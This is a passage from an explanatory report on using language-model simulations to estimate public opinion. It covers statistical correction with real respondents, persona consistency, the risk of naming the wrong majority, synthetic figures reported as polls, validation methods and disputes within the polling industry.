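A single correction for the whole population can make estimates for some groups less accurate. Suppose a model overestimates support by 2 points among women and 14 among men. Subtracting the average error of 8 points makes the estimate 6 points too low for women and 6 too high for men. Krsteski and colleagues found a similar effect in the diet survey, where correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error also fell for five other groups.

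Correcting each group separately requires enough real respondents in each one. A group that makes up a tenth of a 200-person sample has only 20. For a share of 50%, their answers give a margin of error of 22 points, and adding a model whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones would reduce it only to 19. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that the usual formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 real answers, so the margin calculated for a smaller group may be wrong.

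Fine-tuning and correction also need separate respondents, because anyone whose answers helped train the model can't provide an independent measure of its error. With 1,000 real answers to the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the least biased estimates when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Other surveys may need a different split, but this result suggests that it is better not to use all the answers for fine-tuning.

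### Counting the model as extra respondents

A simpler method needs only the model's stated percentages and no predictions about individuals. Bang and colleagues use their measure of a model's worth in respondents, r, as its weight in an average:

(n × human share + r × model share)/(n + r)

For Claude Fable 5.2 on older surveys, r was about 23. If 50% of 200 real people support a policy and the model estimates 62%, the combined figure is (200 × 50 + 23 × 62)/223, or 51.2%. On average across many questions, such an estimate is as accurate as a poll of 223 people. Giving the model any weight up to twice the correct one is better than leaving it out.

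Taking a weighted average of the model's and the survey's answers has the same effect as adding 23 respondents, whatever the survey's size, while the gain from prediction-powered inference is a percentage of the sample. Wei and Zhu found a 2.8% gain, which would exceed 23 respondents only in surveys of over about 800 people. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. The weighted average also keeps some of the model's bias. If the model is 40 points off on a question, it moves the estimate from 200 interviews by about 4 points in the wrong direction.

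The value of r depends partly on how researchers define it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposed an earlier measure, based on whether confidence intervals are wide enough, that gives roughly half as many respondents on the older surveys as Bang and colleagues' definition. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, combining models doesn't help much because they made many of the same errors. All sixteen together were worth 25 people, two more than the best one alone.

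Including real answers to other questions in the prompt helped much more. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents without them, 38 with the results of three other questions from the same survey, and 50 with the results of half the survey. The largest gains came when the prompt included the results of a closely related question, such as one about another politician's popularity.

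Some of this gain may come from the model picking up peculiarities of the survey's sample, which would also affect the answers it was predicting, rather than from better knowledge of the public. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. Adding the model's estimates to a full set of answers also worked better than using them to replace questions. With 50 interviews per question in both cases, asking 50 people everything and adding the model's estimates was as accurate as surveying 81 people, while asking 100 people half the questions and using the model to predict the rest was as accurate as surveying 72.

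A poll's overall result can improve a model's estimates for groups. Suppose a poll finds 54% support overall, while a model estimates 62% overall and 72% among graduates. The model's overall estimate is 8 points too high, and its estimate for graduates is probably too high by a similar amount. Subtracting 8 points gives an estimate of 64% for graduates. With this adjustment, Claude Fable 5.2's group estimates were as accurate as a survey of 116 members of the group, up from 27 without it. Putting the real overall result in the prompt raised this to 163 members, which corresponds to a margin of error of about 8 points.

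Combining model answers with real ones offers a way to make up for the shortage of interviews in small groups, but the main evidence comes from one American pollster and 20 familiar groups, such as women, young people and Republicans. That evidence doesn't show that the method works for narrow combinations of traits, where models have less to learn from and there are few real answers to check them against.

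### Making one person's answers fit together

A model can estimate the percentages for each question accurately and still get wrong which opinions go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompting with fine-tuning on Reddit posts by members of different groups. The fine-tuned model came closer to the World Values Survey on individual questions. Personas did slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together across groups, but neither method matched the human pattern.

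*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that ordinary personas are too consistent across issues. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Raising the temperature or adding life stories weakened the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. When personas from one model answered the same questions twice, their answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent as those of real people interviewed ten days apart.

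To solve this, the researchers give each persona stable reasons to depart from its party: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and, for many personas, views on particular issues that are more liberal or conservative than the party's. Personas with little interest in politics depart from the party line more often, as political scientists have found that real people do. The researchers then adjust the answers to match real survey results for the whole public and for each party.

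In one survey, the remaining error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with at least 2.24 for other personas whose answers were about as consistent as real people's. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The method requires the real percentages for the same questions, so it can't estimate what share of the public holds a view. It may help someone who already has a poll's published results and wants to explore how opinions combine.

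Fine-tuning on one question at a time can cause the opposite problem. If a model draws each answer separately, a simulated person may be very satisfied with life on one question and very unhappy on the next. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model to predict how common each answer is and another to fill in whole questionnaires, basing each answer on the ones before it. They then kept more of the questionnaires that brought the overall percentages closer to the first model's predictions.

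Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to related questions agree, and is usually between 0 and 1. With 1,000 real respondents to learn from, the average error in alpha fell from 0.41 for single-question training to 0.07, and the percentages for individual questions were no less accurate. The main tests covered personal values and teachers' confidence in their work, where several questions measure the same trait. Estimating opinions on separate political issues is a different problem. The method also needs complete questionnaires from real people.

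If a researcher has those questionnaires, a language model may be unnecessary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. It compared the models' answers with those of a Gaussian copula, a statistical method fitted to the answers of 163 other employees. The copula draws related random numbers for each imaginary person and converts them into answers, preserving how common each answer is and how answers go together. The paper scored every method from 0 to 1 on the distributions, correlations and other patterns in its answers.

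| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The 100 employees themselves | 0.886 |
| Copula | 0.824 |
| Best language model | 0.814 |

The copula and the best language model were nearly tied, and which one ranked higher depended on how much weight the score gave to each pattern. The copula had real answers to the same questions, while the language models in this comparison did not. But in a separate test, showing language models some real people's answers did not close the gap between their answers and real data. The survey was also small and about work rather than politics.

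A language model can add a lot when nobody has answered a question yet, a case where a copula can't estimate the answers. Bang and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict poll results from the wording of a question and other real results, and its estimates were worth 9 respondents. Giving it Claude Fable 5.2's estimates as well raised the figure to 34.

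## The risks and uses of model estimates of majority opinion

Mainly researchers correct model estimates with new interviews so far. Many of the companies, campaigns and chatbot users who rely on these estimates have no answers from real people to check them against. How much this matters depends on how evenly divided the public is and on how people use the estimate.

### Who relies on the estimates

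Businesses have put the most money into simulated opinion. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that Simile, whose clients survey digital twins instead of running market research, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. According to Cummins, the established survey firms Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics also market synthetic respondents to supplement or replace real people. YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins, which it says are based on continuously updated data about real people.

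Political campaigns rarely publish their research, so there is less evidence about them. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) presents AI focus groups as a tool that campaigns are about to adopt, but gives no figures for how many already use them. Academics mostly use simulated respondents to plan experiments or test the method itself.

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the results of a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026. Only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. Most of the 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues.

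Other surveys give very different figures. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. In Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check*, only 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 44% of adults gave a reason for using chatbots to learn about politics, most often to check a fact. But Verasight asked people why they used chatbots this way, with "never" as one of the answers, which may have encouraged some to pick a reason.

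People also read AI answers without seeking them out, because Google puts AI summaries in its search results. Anchor Change cites a Caucus AI finding that 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates. None of these figures measures how many people ask AI what the majority thinks.

### When an error changes the answer

Suppose a model's errors are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 points, which is roughly the accuracy of the best model in Bang and colleagues' test on new polls. If 54% of the public support a policy, the model will get the majority wrong whenever its estimate is more than 4 points (0.57 standard deviations) too low, which happens 28% of the time. If true support is 65%, the estimate has to be more than 15 points too low, which happens less than 2% of the time.

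The table compares the model with a poll whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. That is about twice what sampling alone would produce in a poll of 1,000 people, to allow for other sources of error.

| True support (%) | Model names the wrong majority (%) | Poll names the wrong majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 44 | 37 |
| 54 | 28 | 9 |
| 58 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 65 | 1.6 | Under 0.1 |

Model estimates and polls both identify the majority reliably when one side is far ahead, but neither is much use when the public is almost evenly split. Polls are most useful between these extremes, where many political disputes fall.

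Bias can make the model much worse at identifying the majority. If its estimates average 5 points too low and true support is 54%, they will fall on the wrong side of 50% in 56% of cases. Running the model again would not reveal the problem, because its errors tend to recur.

Some decisions depend on a threshold other than 50%. Florida, for example, requires 60% of the vote to amend its constitution. If 65% of voters support an amendment, the unbiased model's estimate will almost always be above 50%, but 24% of the time it will be below 60%. A campaign that relied on such an estimate might give up on an amendment that would have passed.

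### Changes of mind and unusual voters

A poll collects new information about the public, while a model predicts answers from older information. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters think the morning after a debate. Within minutes, the model produces a convincing answer that did not come from any voter.

A model can't detect a change in opinion that has left no trace in its data. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, since most opinions change slowly and a model with access to the news may predict some shifts. It may have mattered in the 2026 Senate races, where Verasight had based its simulated electorate on 2024. Porter argues that models are safer in consumer research because tastes change more slowly than politics. Sudden shifts may be less of a problem there, but Verasight's simulations were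 less accurate on everyday life than on politics, so stable opinions don't guarantee good estimates.

The evidence that models misdescribe some groups is stronger. Chapekis and colleagues, among others, found large errors about Republicans. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that suggests one reason. When models answered as members of a group, their answers were closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say. Models were also less consistent when a persona combined views that don't usually go together, such as conservative politics and openness to immigration.

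Such combinations can decide elections. In Arizona in 2024, Donald Trump won about 52% of the vote and a measure to protect abortion rights won about 62%. If everyone voted on both, at least 14% of voters must have voted for both Trump and the measure. A simulation that gave every Trump voter the typical Republican view of abortion would have predicted the measure's defeat.

Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale whom Karpas interviewed, says that models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly, and that outliers can influence other people and shift political opinion.

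### What a false majority can do

People's beliefs about the majority can change their behaviour. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told the real figure to a randomly chosen half of the men, who were then about 9 percentage points more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Several months later, about 16% of these men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

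The researchers gave the men accurate information, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a false figure. But if a chatbot reported that most men opposed women working, it could plausibly reinforce the mistaken belief that had held these men back.

A false estimate of majority opinion probably has a smaller effect on what people are willing to say. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski combined 66 studies in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it. One wrong answer from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to silence many people. The effect could be larger if millions of people received the same wrong answer, but no published study appears to have tested this.

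Politicians also respond to estimates of opinion. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) describes an experiment in which Butler and Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico state legislators the results of a survey of their own constituents about a spending proposal. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' views. A legislator who believed a wrong estimate might vote against what constituents want while trying to represent them.

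Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor, told Karpas how such an error could spread. If political leaders use AI to learn what the public thinks and then publicly repeat its estimates, people may come to accept an artificial picture of their own opinions. The concern is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened on a large scale.

Model estimates could also correct false beliefs. In a 2022 study, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported several major climate policies, while people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. A model that was typically 7 points off would give most people a much more accurate estimate than they have now. Relying on a model's estimate is most dangerous when it replaces a recent poll or a well-founded belief.

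### Choosing a prompt that gives the desired result

An analyst who dislikes a simulated result can change the prompt and run it again for almost nothing. Suppose 46% of the public support a policy, and an analyst tries ten prompts whose estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or nearly 54%. By publishing only that estimate, the analyst can make a minority look like a majority without inventing any data. This can also happen without bad intentions, because an analyst who expects a majority may stop adjusting the prompt once one appears.

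Cummins measured how much analysts' choices can change a simulated result. In his study of racial preference and belief in a just world, he simulated the 85 participants with 252 combinations of model, settings, personal details and ways of presenting the questions. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real participants, but the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong relationship in either direction. With only 85 people in each sample, chance alone could produce correlations from about 0 to 0.5 across 252 samples, but not a range as wide as the simulated one.

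No simple rule identified the right combination. The most accurate one, with a correlation of 0.24, used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. The correlation fell to −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and to zero at 0.5. Combinations that ranked individuals well tended to be slightly worse at estimating the relationship between the scales.

Pollsters also make choices that affect their results, including how they word questions and weight answers. But a new poll costs thousands of dollars, which limits how often they can try again. Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with and how they will judge success. He also recommends that they publish the results of all reasonable set-ups. His experiments show that analysts could choose among very different results, but they don't measure how often analysts do this.

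### Synthetic results that return as evidence

In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The figures came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI. According to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, Axios presented the figures as the views of American adults and later added an editor's note explaining what Aaru does.

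50+1 (2026), a polling website that refuses to collect synthetic polls, found another case in the same week, a Public Sentiment Institute poll that combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents (23% of the sample). Such a mixture can reverse a result. If 48% of the real people and 62% of the agents supported a policy, the published figure would be 51%.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) changed its rules in response to the new technology. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) states that AI-generated responses are not research participants and that researchers must identify them as AI-generated. The March 2026 draft of the code also bars calling AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". AAPOR's summary of the proposed changes adds that researchers should report how many human responses an estimate is based on and how they created any artificial sample. Following these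 rules would have exposed both cases, but a professional code can't bind companies or news sites that haven't agreed to it.

A published synthetic result can mislead readers and make chatbots' answers less accurate. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat the figure the same day, and a later model could learn it in training. Suppose support for a policy has fallen from 60% to 45%, and each new model's estimate is the average of the figures published since the last model. If half of those figures are synthetic and repeat the previous model's estimate, the next model will estimate 52.5% and the one after that 48.8%. If 90% are synthetic, the estimates will be 58.5% and 57.2%, so they will take far longer to approach 45%.

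News outlets have already reported synthetic results as if they were polls, but the problem of models training on such results is still hypothetical. Nobody appears to have measured what share of published opinion figures is synthetic, and developers can filter their training data.

AI text can also enter real surveys. In Mercer's 2024 opt-in survey, about 1% of the written answers appeared to come from AI. He notes that the survey may have missed subtler examples, and models have improved a great deal since then.

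### Pretesting, exploration and the limits of human polls

Researchers can safely use simulated respondents for tasks where an error would do little harm and someone will check the result. A trial run with a model can reveal an instruction that is easy to misread, or a questionnaire that sends people to the wrong follow-up question. Researchers can also generate artificial data to test their analysis before they pay for interviews. Models are less suitable for choosing between two wordings, because their answers don't change with wording as people's do. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024) explored whether models could speed up the design of open-ended questions. The claim in its title is a reason not to treat the models' answers as data.

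Models may also help researchers decide which ideas to test on people, but Hullman and colleagues show that the results can be misleading. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the models also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

Suppose one model had both of these rates, and 10 of 100 possible experiments would show a real effect. The model would pick about 8 of those 10, but also 75 of the other 90. Only about 10% of its picks would show a real effect, no better than choosing at random. This is a worst case, and the sizes of the simulated effects provide more information. Hullman and colleagues report correlations between simulated and human effect sizes of about 0.5 in one large comparison and 0.85 in another. Researchers should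 therefore use models to rank ideas rather than to decide whether an effect exists.

Companies can use simulated ratings to narrow a list of product ideas. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study that compared such ratings with 57 consumer surveys by Colgate-Palmolive. The AI method reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys. However, the surveys measured what people said they would buy, not what they later bought.

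Novelli advises political parties against using simulated focus groups to learn how voters feel or how they make sense of politics. He says a party can use them to help decide what to do if the simulation is realistic enough for the risk involved. Brainstorming carries almost no risk because the party can discard a bad idea, but a decision to join an alliance is too important to base on simulated voters.

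The weaknesses of human polls also strengthen the case for using models. Even Pew's carefully recruited panel has a cumulative response rate of only 3%, and cheap opt-in polls also attract bogus respondents. Suppose 7% of a sample answer "yes" to everything. If 54% of genuine respondents support a policy, the poll will show 57%, a modest error. But if only 2% support political violence, the poll will show nearly 9%, more than four times the real figure.

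Screening doesn't always solve this problem. In Mercer's survey, trap questions cut the share of people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions from 7% to 1%. Keeping only people the researchers could match to a voter file raised that share to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses. A model might well be more accurate than a bad opt-in poll about a rare behaviour, but testing this would require a good random sample for comparison.

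### How to validate a simulation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated people. In the first, which they call heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people on some questions and then trust it on others. In the second, statistical calibration, researchers correct the model's estimates with new human answers, as in prediction-powered inference.

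Heuristic validation gives a guarantee only if the model did not learn the test questions or similar ones in training, and if its errors do not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate, such as the difference between two groups.

Researchers can partly meet the first condition by using questions newer than the model. Confirming the second would require the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace. Even a highly accurate model can bias an analysis that uses its labels. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model classified 90% of cases correctly, but using its labels in a regression biased the result by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

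They conclude that heuristic validation can support exploratory research but not the final test of a hypothesis. Their argument is mainly about experiments, but it applies to polls too. A company whose estimates matched 20 published polls has not shown that its next estimate will be accurate, especially if the question is about a new topic.

Researchers can make such a record more informative by defining a full set of cases in advance and testing a random sample of them, a method described by Hullman and colleagues. A company with 500 questions could choose 50 at random, interview people about them, and use the results to estimate the model's average error on the other 450. This error estimate would be valid even if the model had memorised some of the answers. But it would not show which of the model's 450 estimates were wrong, or how the model would do on a different set of questions.

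### Where pollsters and companies disagree

Pew Research Center objects to simulated opinion for reasons beyond accuracy. In its Q&A, Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on survey methods, says that polls give the public a voice and tell leaders about the hardships people face. Deane says Pew's researchers do use AI to write code and sort written answers into categories.

Verian, a research company, also argues that synthetic samples can't replace real people's views, especially on fast-moving issues or when the research informs public policy. The argument about giving people a voice is strongest for public policy, because a government that claims public support for a law should be able to point to people who expressed it. A company choosing a toothpaste flavour mainly needs an accurate prediction.

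NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, is more open to combining synthetic and human respondents. Its paper *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* considers the promise and pitfalls of synthetic respondents. Christian also co-authored a talk on integrating them with randomly recruited human panels, according to the programme of JSM (2026), a statistics conference.

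Some in the industry think the published tests are unfair. *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, by the research firm Naxion, points out that most independent researchers build their own simulated people with general-purpose models, which makes poor results almost inevitable. Naxion accepts that the best commercial systems may not be much better, and says that sellers rarely offer them for independent testing. The criticism is reasonable, but sellers could address it by allowing such tests.

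Most of these organisations have a financial interest in the outcome. Verasight, Verian and NORC earn money from interviewing people, Simile and Aaru earn it from simulating them, and YouGov does both. They also disagree less than it appears, since YouGov's twins and most of the better simulations rely on data from real people.

### What a chatbot should say

A chatbot that can search the web should answer a question about majority opinion with a poll, if a good one exists. It should name the pollster, the population, the date and the question wording, and confirm that the respondents were people. For example, it might answer that 54% of US adults supported a policy in a random-sample poll of 1,000 people in October 2026, with 41% opposed and 5% unsure. It should add that the margin of error was about 3 points, that the total error could be twice as large, and that it found no newer poll.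 Saying only that "most Americans support it" would leave out how narrow the majority is and how quickly the figure might go out of date.

If there is no suitable poll, the chatbot should say that the figure is its own estimate and give a realistic range. If the error in its estimates has a standard deviation of 7 points, an estimate of 54% has a 95% range of about 40% to 68%, so the chatbot should say that the majority could be on either side. To keep the chance of naming the wrong majority below 5%, it should claim a majority only when its estimate is at least 62%, assuming that all levels of support were equally likely beforehand. The threshold should be higher for subjects, countries and groups on which the chatbot is less accurate.
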